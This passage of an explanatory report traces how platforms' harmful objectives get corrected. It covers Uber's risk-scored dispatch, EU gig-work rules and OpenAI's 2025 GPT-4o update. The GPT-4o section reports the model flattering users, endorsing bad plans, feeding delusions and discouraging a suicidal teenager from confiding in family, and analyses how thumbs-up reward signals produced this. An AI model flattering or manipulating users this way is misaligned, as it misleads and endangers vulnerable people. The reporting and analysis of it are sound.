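Drivers, too, evaded DiDi's rules. Caixin found online groups selling fake registrations for people who didn't qualify and "whitewashing", which deleted penalty points from a driver's record for 600 to 1,500 yuan. After Zhao's death, DiDi locked out many drivers with past complaints. Quick whitewashing disappeared, but an agent still offered a version that took several days. DiDi also had a reason not to check drivers too closely, because it needed a huge fleet to attract passengers and stricter checks reduced the number of drivers.

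### Uber's risk scores

Uber had a much better measure of the danger than DiDi did. *Uber's festering sexual assault problem* (The Star, 2025), a syndicated New York Times investigation based on sealed court records and internal documents, reports that Uber's data scientists concluded in 2016 that safety incidents were rare but predictable. By 2017 they were building a model with 43 predictors, such as a driver's record, passengers' feedback and the number of bars near the pickup. The resulting tool, Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch, scores each possible pairing of driver and rider.

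Uber tested the tool in Los Angeles in 2018 and found that it "correctly anticipated 15% of sexual assaults" on basic rides. That figure means little without the share of trips the tool flagged. If it flagged 1% of trips, those trips were 15 times as likely as the average trip to involve a sexual assault, but if it flagged 15%, it did no better than chance. A few months later, an Uber presentation called the tool potentially the most effective intervention against sexual assault. By 2022 it covered the whole country. A 2024 document noted that the system "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk".

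This can happen without any malfunction, because Uber considers distance and who else is nearby, as well as risk, when dispatching a driver. Suppose one driver is 3 minutes away with a risk score of 0.81 and another is 8 minutes away with a score of 0.41. If the software adds the minutes to the risk score times a weight and chooses the lower total, it picks the safer driver only when the weight is above 12.5 (5 extra minutes ÷ the 0.4 difference in risk). With a lower weight, it sends the nearer driver despite having recorded the higher risk. Uber hasn't published its formula, so the real weight is unknown.

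The score came up in a Phoenix court in January 2026, when a jury heard the case of Jaylynn Dean, who said her driver had raped her in November 2023. According to Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent*, her trip had scored 0.81 out of 1, above the average for late-night rides in the area, and Uber never told her. Sunny Wong, Uber's director of applied science, testified that the score is not a probability of assault and that it ignores the driver's gender and past complaints. The omission of complaints is surprising, since the 2017 plan had included drivers' safety records. Steel's follow-up for the Times, *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road*, found that many drivers accused of serious assaults had earlier complaints against them.

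Dean's lawyer suggested that Uber could prevent half of all reported assaults by blocking the 10% of trips with the highest scores. If so, a trip in that group is nine times as dangerous as one outside it: (50/10) ÷ (50/90) = 9. But Uber says the most serious kind of assault occurs on one in 5 million trips, so even with such a good filter, it would have to block a million trips to prevent one. Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, argued that refusing every late-night request from a bar would leave people stranded and encourage some to drive drunk.

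That is a strong argument against blocking trips, but Uber could instead have told riders about the risk, sent a driver from further away, or required cameras. A 2017 presentation found that cameras would be affordable and would reduce misconduct. According to internal communications, Uber decided against requiring them largely because that kind of control could undermine its claim that drivers are independent contractors. Nilles said that privacy and practical problems mattered just as much.

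Matching women passengers with women drivers took even longer. Uber introduced a version in Saudi Arabia in 2019 and found that the pairings made rides much safer. In the United States, it feared discrimination suits and other litigation that might cost more than $100 million. It planned a US pilot for November 2024, postponed it days after the presidential election, and announced tests in three cities on 23 July 2025. The Times published its investigation two weeks later, so the article could have prompted the announcement only if Uber expected it.

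### The size of the problem, and Uber's reply

Court records show that 400,181 US trips led to reports of sexual assault or misconduct between 2017 and 2022, about one every eight minutes. Uber had disclosed 12,522 serious assaults for the same years. Nilles said that about 75% of the 400,181 reports concerned less serious conduct, such as flirting or comments on someone's appearance. The remaining reports, about 100,000, are still eight times the figure Uber disclosed, although Uber had not audited them and some may be false.

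Nilles (2025) replied publicly in *Uber’s record on safety is clear* that Uber provided 6.3 billion US trips in those six years, so reports of every kind came from about 0.006% of them. She added that the rate of serious assault reports had fallen by 44%, and that the matching tool had cut the rate of assault and misconduct reports by 10%. The two reductions cover different categories of report, but they suggest that most of the improvement came from something other than the matching tool. A 10% cut is still worthwhile, which makes the four years between the test and the national rollout harder to defend.

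Juries have disagreed about Uber's responsibility. In 2025 a San Francisco jury found the company negligent but not legally responsible for a 2016 assault. On 5 February 2026 the Phoenix jury found no negligence or defective design, but held Uber liable for $8.5 million because the driver had acted as its apparent agent (Insurance Journal (2026), *Uber Jury Awards $8.5 Million Damages in Sexual Assault Case*). The plaintiff's lawyers had asked for about $144 million. Uber said the verdict showed that it had "acted responsibly" and announced an appeal. In April a Charlotte jury awarded $5,000 to a woman whose driver had grabbed her thigh (McAvoy (2026), *Uber hit with $5,000 jury verdict for driver's creepy behavior*). In October Uber settled another federal test case just before opening statements.

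None of these verdicts orders a change to the matching software, but the reasoning in Phoenix could affect it more than a finding of negligence would. A company can protect itself from negligence claims by taking the usual precautions, but if it is liable for its drivers' conduct, it pays for each assault whatever precautions it took. If the ruling survives appeal and other courts follow it, Uber will have a financial reason to give the risk score more weight, possibly a strong one, since about 3,000 similar suits are pending.

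### A European right to challenge the software

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive on 14 October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive gives them the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

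These rights would help a driver like those in New York find out why the app had locked him out and have a person review the decision. They do less to change the objective behind it, because a reviewer can restore one driver's access without changing the target that led the company to lock out thousands. China's 2026 agreements on platform algorithms at least make the rules themselves negotiable. In Europe, information about the system might let a union or a journalist show the pattern of lockouts without collecting screenshots from hundreds of drivers.

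The directive also presumes that a worker is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. For workers who gain employee status, this could remove much of the problem that New York's formula tries to solve, if national law counts waiting as working time. But companies can game this test too. A company that wants to keep its drivers self-employed has a reason to avoid visible forms of control, including mandatory cameras and safety training. Uber's records from 2017 suggest this is a realistic worry.

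Only four of the 27 EU countries met the deadline: Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). In mid-October, the directive was not fully in force anywhere, according to *Zero for 27* (2026), on the commentator's blog Thoughts of European. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had passed the necessary laws, while about half of the other 24 were still debating bills. Unions warn that some of the countries that missed the deadline plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026).

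## Rollback and correction in the case of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew a harmful update to ChatGPT in five days, whereas New York needed more than five years to stop lockouts from lowering ride-hailing drivers' pay. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the underlying model, GPT-4o, flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. By 29 April OpenAI had restored an earlier version, but it flattered people too. OpenAI changed the training itself with a new model, GPT-5, on 7 August. Paying users protested at losing GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for them within a day and kept it in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026.

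### How several scores become one

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter people, agree with them or approve of their plans when it shouldn't. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how training can make a model sycophantic. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of data and train it further on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets, as Facebook decided how many points a comment was worth.

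For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and they can rate an answer long before they find out whether its advice was good.

Suppose a man asks whether he should put his savings into a café that sells only cold soup. A candid answer would list the risks, while a flattering one would praise his courage. The scores below are invented.

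| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs signal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total with thumbs at 20% | 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.58 |
| Total with thumbs at 40% | 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.64 | 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.66 |

The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.30 higher, but once thumbs ratings carry more than 37.5% of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher overall. Its lead is only 0.02, but training repeats the comparison over many prompts and pushes the model toward flattery each time.

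Testing changes one at a time can miss this. If two separate changes each gave 20% of the weight to a signal that favours flattery as the thumbs ratings do, the candid answer would still score higher with either change alone, but not with both. OpenAI's update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

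Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that staff concluded they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that this was apparently the first time OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this way, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

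### Why the tests passed

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. Users liked the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. According to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the winning version, known internally as HH, also made users more likely to return daily.

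None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured users' approval, which the update had been partly trained to win. Facebook had made a similar mistake when it judged a fix to its feed by the metric the fix was supposed to restrain.

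Only people who talked to the model at length noticed a problem, and the two accounts differ on how clearly those people described it. OpenAI reports that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. Either way, managers relied on the good metrics over a few people's impressions. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such impressions block a release even when the metrics look good.

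### Five days in April

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the problem and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began the rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | Completed it after about 24 hours |

Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged more serious effects, including answers that fuelled anger or urged people to act on impulse.

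The system prompt is the written instructions a model receives along with the user's messages. OpenAI could change it within hours, but such changes affect answers less than further training does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying". *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported that experts were already warning there was no easy fix. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. YouTube had made much the same change when it began surveying viewers.

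### The version that came back

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. It lacked whatever HH had added, so the rollback reduced the harmful pressure. But Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, and GG was one of them, so the correction was only partial. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back any further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

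There were signs of trouble before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

The tendency was older still. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) notes that training on human preferences can favour agreeable answers in general. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had tested its technology around 2020, when lonely people were using it through the companion app Replika. It sometimes gave disturbing answers about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her tests concerned another product, though, so they are too early to be the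 starting point for measuring how long GPT-4o's correction took.

The Times found nearly 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. An accountant in New York read in its replies that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto read that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, talked with ChatGPT about suicide from March until he took his own life in April. ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family.

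These cases show that the answers were dangerous, but not how often ChatGPT caused a crisis. Some of its hundreds of millions of users would have become ill anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure includes people whose illness had nothing to do with the chatbot. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with MIT in late 2024, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use ChatGPT more. OpenAI could not have determined how often ChatGPT caused crises from its own records that spring, because it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

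### A penalty for flattery, and the users who objected

For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). This meets the test for a correction, because training now treated the same flattering answer differently. In the café example, suppose the sycophancy score is 0.1 for the candid answer and 0.8 for the flattering one, and training subtracts a fifth of it:

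- candid: 0.64 − 0.02 = 0.62
- flattering: 0.66 − 0.16 = 0.50

The candid answer again scores highest, although thumbs ratings still make up 40% of the score. The penalty works only on flattery that the scoring system detects, and YouTube's exception for borderline videos has the same limit.

On OpenAI's own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. Some of this improvement could reflect the model learning to satisfy OpenAI's scoring system, if the company used similar scoring for training and testing. But an outside audit summarised by Klem and Peters also found a large improvement. In long simulated ChatGPT conversations, the average intensity of flattery fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5.

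Many users did not want the correction. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some users said they felt they had lost a friend. Unlike the delivery riders and warehouse workers who had asked for corrections, some of the people exposed to the harm from GPT-4o opposed one.

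Their objection deserves some weight. OpenAI (2026) later reported that subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to the new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Most of them were presumably in no danger, and an adult may reasonably prefer a friendly chatbot to a cold one. But a user who has come to believe he is living in a simulation may prefer the model that agrees with him, so his preference is poor evidence that the model is good for him.

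OpenAI then made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with touches such as "Good question". In a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its user forum, OpenAI reported that internal tests found no increase in sycophancy. The tests were necessary because training a model to be warmer can make it more sycophantic, according to evidence cited by Klem and Peters.

By that October, OpenAI had changed what training rewarded, but it still judged ChatGPT partly by how many people came back. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 3 update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. The same month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing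 daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. If that share applied to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, about 800,000 people were still choosing it. Days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some of them had tried to build their own versions.

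### Flattery in the models of 2026

Klem and Peters tested four chatbots on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose 1,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 1,000 other conflicts, each told from both sides. A chatbot counted as morally sycophantic if it told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault. The study also counted answers that validated the author, softened criticism or accepted a one-sided account.

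Over all four measures, ChatGPT-5.3 was sycophantic in 81.6% of cases in the consumer app and 63.6% through the API, which software developers use. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic in their apps, while DeepSeek was less so. The researchers couldn't tell which features of the apps caused the gap. A safety test run through the API may therefore understate the sycophancy that the public sees.

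OpenAI's test and the outside audit measured different things, so these percentages don't mean that ChatGPT got worse after GPT-5. Softened criticism can also be ordinary tact. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge three of the four measures, although they compared its judgements with those of two people. The moral measure needed no judge, and on it the app was 24 percentage points more sycophantic than the API.

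*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was already inclined to do than against it, and there has been no significant trend in this tendency since 2024. A newer model can also be more sycophantic than its predecessor. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. The rise was small by statistical convention, but it is a reason to repeat the test for every release.

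Conlon and Schwardmann also found evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation. They asked 1,500 people which way they leaned on economic decisions, such as how to invest money, and then had them decide. Talking to an ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, probably because it also gave them useful information. People who got a more flattering version found it slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. If that holds generally, companies don't benefit from making their chatbots ever more flattering.

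That is hard to reconcile with the higher return rate of HH, but HH differed from the alternatives in more than tone. The experiment also used short conversations about choices that weren't very emotional, and its averages could hide a few people who badly want to be agreed with. It is good evidence that sycophancy does little damage to everyday decisions, though only weak evidence about its effect on someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day.

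OpenAI has improved its methods since April 2025. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last answer in real past conversations and counted how often it broke OpenAI's rules. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast about 40% fewer unacceptable answers on mental health than with GPT-5.5. The April update lacked a test on realistic conversations, but such a test would also need to score answers for flattery to catch the same problem.

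### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, 19 days after the release of GPT-5, so their suit can't have triggered that correction. It may have hastened later safeguards, since OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that its protections could "degrade" in long conversations.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, according to *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた* on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records companies' conduct. Some suits over ChatGPT do not concern flattery. In one described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off her anti-seizure medication.

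Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of promising safety while selling a harmful product. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to increase engagement and dependency. OpenAI could answer the main accusation by changing its promises instead of its training, just as Meta could have satisfied the New Mexico jury with clearer warnings. The engagement claims bear more directly on the objective and could lead to the disclosure of documents on how OpenAI weighted its reward signals.

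California has combined many of the private suits into one proceeding. As of 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

### Why the rollback was fast and the correction slower

Four conditions helped OpenAI with the rollback in April. First, OpenAI alone controlled ChatGPT, so one decision changed the model for everybody, whereas China's delivery riders depended on several platforms and their contractors. Second, OpenAI had kept an earlier version. This helps only if that version lacks the fault, which may not be true for other objectives of AI models. Third, the symptoms were visible in a single answer that anyone could post online, unlike a back injury that develops over a year. Fourth, OpenAI gave up little by rolling back, because GG kept the gains in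 mathematics and coding, and the loudest users hated HH.

The first two conditions also applied in August, when they allowed OpenAI to bring the more sycophantic model back just as quickly. They explain the speed of both changes, but the direction depended on what users complained about, which was too much flattery in April and too little warmth in August. The enthusiastic emails of March had prompted an inquiry but no rollback.

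Any measure of the delay in correcting the objective itself has to start before HH. The March emails are the best starting point, although the people who sent them were delighted and OpenAI only later understood the emails as a warning.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the April release, 24 April 2025 | Rollback complete, 29 April 2025 | 5 days |
| Emails to Altman, March 2025 | GPT-5 trained against sycophancy, 7 August 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
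| Emails to Altman, March 2025 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | About 11 months |

If the emails are not accepted as evidence of harm, the delay can be counted from 2 May 2025, when OpenAI itself described the dangers, and GPT-5 arrived about three months later. Four to five months is the fairest figure for most users, who got GPT-5 by default. For subscribers who went back to GPT-4o, the delay was 11 months. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers can still use the old model through the API, so the delay has no end date for people whose apps rely on it.

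## What sets off a correction, and how long it takes

OpenAI's delay of four to five months is one of the shortest among the eleven harmful objectives in the table below. Companies or regulators have corrected four of the eleven, after 3 to 67 months. The other seven remain at least partly in force, six of them after seven years or more. News coverage set off some of the fastest changes. Regulators and courts were slower but could force a company to change. Companies acted on their own data mainly when they had little to lose by it. Research on drug withdrawals suggests that delays of several years are common even where an authority can take a product off the market.

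### Eleven objectives side by side

Each delay starts at the first documented evidence of harm and ends at the correction, or at 5 December 2026 if there has been none. A partial correction doesn't end the delay. "Running" means much of the pressure remains, or outsiders can't check whether it has gone. A dash means no date is public. If only the year of the first evidence is public, the delay starts at the end of that year.

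| Objective | First evidence | Known inside | Exposed | First change | Correction | Measured fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiDi Hitch, growth | May 2018 | May 2018 | May 2018 | May 2018 | August 2018, by closure (3 months) | – |
| GPT-4o, flattery | March 2025 | April 2025 | April 2025 | April 2025 | August 2025 (5 months) | August 2025 |
| Facebook, points for "angry" | November 2018 | November 2018 | September 2021 | Early 2020 | October 2020 (23 months) | After the cut |
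| New York lockouts | 2019 | 2019 | By summer 2024 | Summer 2024 | August 2025 (67 months) | – |
| TikTok, viewing time | November 2023 | By October 2024 | November 2023 | – | Running (37 months) | – |
| Amazon, pace of work | November 2019 | August 2020 | November 2019 | March 2020, for seven months | Running (84 months) | 2020, during the pause |
| Instagram, teenagers' feeds | 2018 | 2018 | September 2021 | By August 2026 | Partial, running (95 months) | – |
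| Facebook, downstream scoring | November 2018 | November 2018 | September 2021 | Spring 2020 | Partial, running (97 months) | In early tests |
| Delivery deadlines in China | June 2017 | April 2018 | September 2020 | September 2020 | Partial, running (113 months) | – |
| Uber, dispatch of risky trips | 2016 | 2016 | August 2025 | 2018, in one city | Partial, running (119 months) | 10% fewer reports, undated |
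| YouTube, watch time | November 2016 | 2016 | By April 2017 | January 2019 | Partial, running (121 months) | By February 2020 |

In several of these cases, most of the delay came after people inside the company knew about the harm. Uber's data scientists had concluded by 2016 that assaults were predictable, but the matching tool did not cover the United States until 2022. Better monitoring would not have saved much of that time. Staff may have known even earlier, because the dates of inside knowledge mostly come from leaks and lawsuits. The date for TikTok, for example, is the month when Kentucky Public Radio and NPR reported the company's own research on compulsive use, which faulty redactions in Kentucky's lawsuit had exposed.

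A quick first change is weak evidence of when the correction will come. Meituan and Ele.me made concessions within a day of the *Renwu* article, but the deadlines remain more than six years later.

### How to tell a trigger from a coincidence

An event triggered a correction if the correction would probably have come much later, or not at all, without it. It helps to estimate how much sooner the correction came because of the event. BuzzFeed News published tests a day before YouTube announced its exception for borderline videos. Those tests probably brought the correction forward by days or weeks, while two years of outside pressure probably brought it forward by much more.

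Nobody can observe whether a company would have corrected the objective without a particular event, but some evidence helps. If the company was already preparing the change before the event, the event is less likely to have caused it. If similar events had not led to a change before, something else must have been different this time. Documents from the time of the decision are better evidence than either, as long as they record the reason managers gave each other and not just the one they gave the press.

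The test can fail when two causes occur together. DiDi closed Hitch three days after a passenger's murder, amid public anger and a summons from officials. Either may have been enough. If so, removing only one would not have prevented the closure, and the test would wrongly rule out both. The solution is to remove both at once, or to apply the test to the murder that caused them.

A trigger also needs the right conditions. When *Renwu* published its article, the political climate had turned against technology companies, and eight extra minutes was a small concession. Neither condition would have produced the change on that day, but without them the article might have had as little effect as the Shanghai police's accident figures.

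### What publicity can and can't do

*Renwu*'s reporting is the best example of journalism triggering a correction, because the companies responded overnight to something they had known about for years. The Wall Street Journal's 2021 reports on Instagram fit this pattern least well. Instagram still ranked teenagers' feeds mainly for engagement 21 months later, although the reports did lead to the lawsuits that ended in the 2026 settlement. Journalism may therefore have been necessary for that settlement but not sufficient.

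*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns to get organisations to abandon an algorithm. By the time of the study, 24 of the systems had been abandoned in at least one place, mostly by the owner's choice. Oregon's human services department had spent four years developing a tool to predict child maltreatment when the Associated Press wrote about it. Two weeks later, after a US senator had also asked about racial bias, the department decided to drop the tool. Owners were more likely to respond promptly when criticism spread widely online. The researchers chose well-documented campaigns, though, so quiet ones are probably missing.

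Journalists' audits also had the most impact of any kind examined in *AI auditing* (2024), a review of internal and external audits of AI systems. Its evidence on journalism comes from two prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, and part of the impact it credits to ProPublica was on later research rather than on a company's software.

Companies may also fix only the problems the public has seen. *Saving Face* (2020) tested commercial facial recognition after earlier audits had exposed racial and gender gaps in accuracy. Amazon's and Microsoft's systems had their smallest gaps in guessing a person's gender, which auditors had publicly tested, but still had large gaps in other tasks. YouTube's exception likewise worked best on the falsehoods the company had named.

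The best evidence that publicity itself changes conduct comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a common rule of sending a press release about serious violations to local newspapers and trade magazines if the penalty exceeded a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. A workplace fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, but other employers are far more likely to read about it. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used this jump in publicity to separate its effect from that of the violations.

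Inspectors later found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector and within 5 kilometres of one whose fine OSHA had publicised in a press release. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) cites earlier research in which an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Publicity about a neighbour's fine therefore seems to have reduced violations about one and a half times as much as an inspection did. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release.

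That number is so high because one release reaches many employers. Johnson's slides for a 2022 talk on the study say that workplaces up to 50 kilometres away improve 75% as much as they would if OSHA inspected them. If the 210 covers the same area, a typical release reached about 280 workplaces (210 ÷ 0.75). The estimate also depends on the method, since Johnson's 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40 inspections. Even at 40 inspections per release, the 288 press releases OSHA issued in the 2019 fiscal year would equal 11,520 inspections, about a third of the number it carried out.

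Johnson's findings are harder to apply to platforms for three reasons. First, the press releases improved safety only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the news to make demands. Second, employers can improve one thing while neglecting another. *Can Regulatory Shaming Amplify the Enforcement Deterrence?* (Huang, 2023) reports that companies with a workplace near a publicised one hired more safety staff but also broke more environmental rules, especially if they were short of money. Third, OSHA had written down what Johnson's employers had to do, but no regulation sets the number of points Facebook may give a comment.

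### Regulators and courts

New York's lockouts are a clear case of a correction that needed regulation. Uber had kept using them after agreeing to phase them out, and it is hard to see why either company would have given up the savings without a new rule. The best counterexample is Washington State's case against Amazon, which the state lost at trial and after which the pace of work stayed the same.

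The difference is partly due to what each authority had to prove. New York wrote the pay formula, so it could change the formula through ordinary rulemaking. Washington had to show that particular jobs caused injuries, using evidence that Amazon largely controlled.

It also matters whether a system can keep running during a dispute. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, opened an investigation and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and resumed the service that spring. The company said throughout that it believed it was complying with the law. The case concerned privacy rather than a harmful target, but it shows how an interim order changes the incentives. OpenAI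 lost users every day until it acted, while Amazon could keep running its warehouses as before until the judge decided.

Meta's settlement with 47 states is the strongest evidence that litigation can set off a correction. Meta agreed to a daily limit for teenagers in the second week of a trial in Oakland, after the 2021 reports and its own research had failed to produce one. The Los Angeles verdict five months earlier is evidence against litigation, because a jury found Meta liable and the feed stayed the same. But that verdict probably changed what Meta expected to lose if it continued with the Oakland trial.

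Courts were also slow in Johnson and colleagues' sample, where every system that a court or executive agency forced out took much longer to remove than the others, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's home-care budgets, and their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts to challenge it. But the settlement guaranteed the clients' original budgets, whereas most owners who dropped a system voluntarily left its past decisions in place.

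People usually sue after the owner has refused to change anything, so lawsuits involve the most stubborn owners, while the corrections credited to journalists include some easy ones. These speeds therefore don't prove that lawsuits are an inefficient trigger. A fair comparison would need similar companies that caused similar harms, some facing lawsuits and others only bad press.

Databases of AI incidents are much larger but contain little information about corrections. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to classify the responses in 6,893 entries from three databases. Depending on the database, 34 to 45% of the entries mentioned legal or regulatory action, and only 20 to 25% mentioned a restriction on the system or its use. Part of that gap comes from news coverage, since lawsuits are public and model retraining usually isn't. The researchers also used just one article per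 incident, generally the first in the record, so they would usually miss corrections made months or years later.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents from one of these databases, of which 48 had a response on record. Most of those responses came from victims, legislators or other outsiders, not from the companies. When the same organisation had both developed and deployed the system, it was easy to know whom to hold responsible. Such incidents made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a response, which means that about 4% of them had a response on record, compared with 6% of the rest. The database's editors began looking for responses only in 2023, so these percentages understate how often anyone responded, but the comparison does not support the idea that companies respond more readily when they are clearly responsible.

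### When a company acts on its own data

Facebook's decision to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero is the strongest example of internal data setting off a correction, because no court, regulator or newspaper had demanded it. YouTube's switch from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for watch time in 2012 was even faster.

Amazon's Project Soteria is the strongest evidence against the idea that internal data triggers corrections. The company's researchers recommended continuing a policy already in place, and managers refused because they were concerned about productivity. The changes at Facebook and YouTube, by contrast, did not hurt the business. Internal data may therefore be enough to prompt a correction that does little harm to the business, but it rarely seems to outweigh the metric the company depends on.

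In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found a comparable pattern in government. They identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned in advance, and recorded every factor that contributed to each decision.

| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency's own doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
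| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
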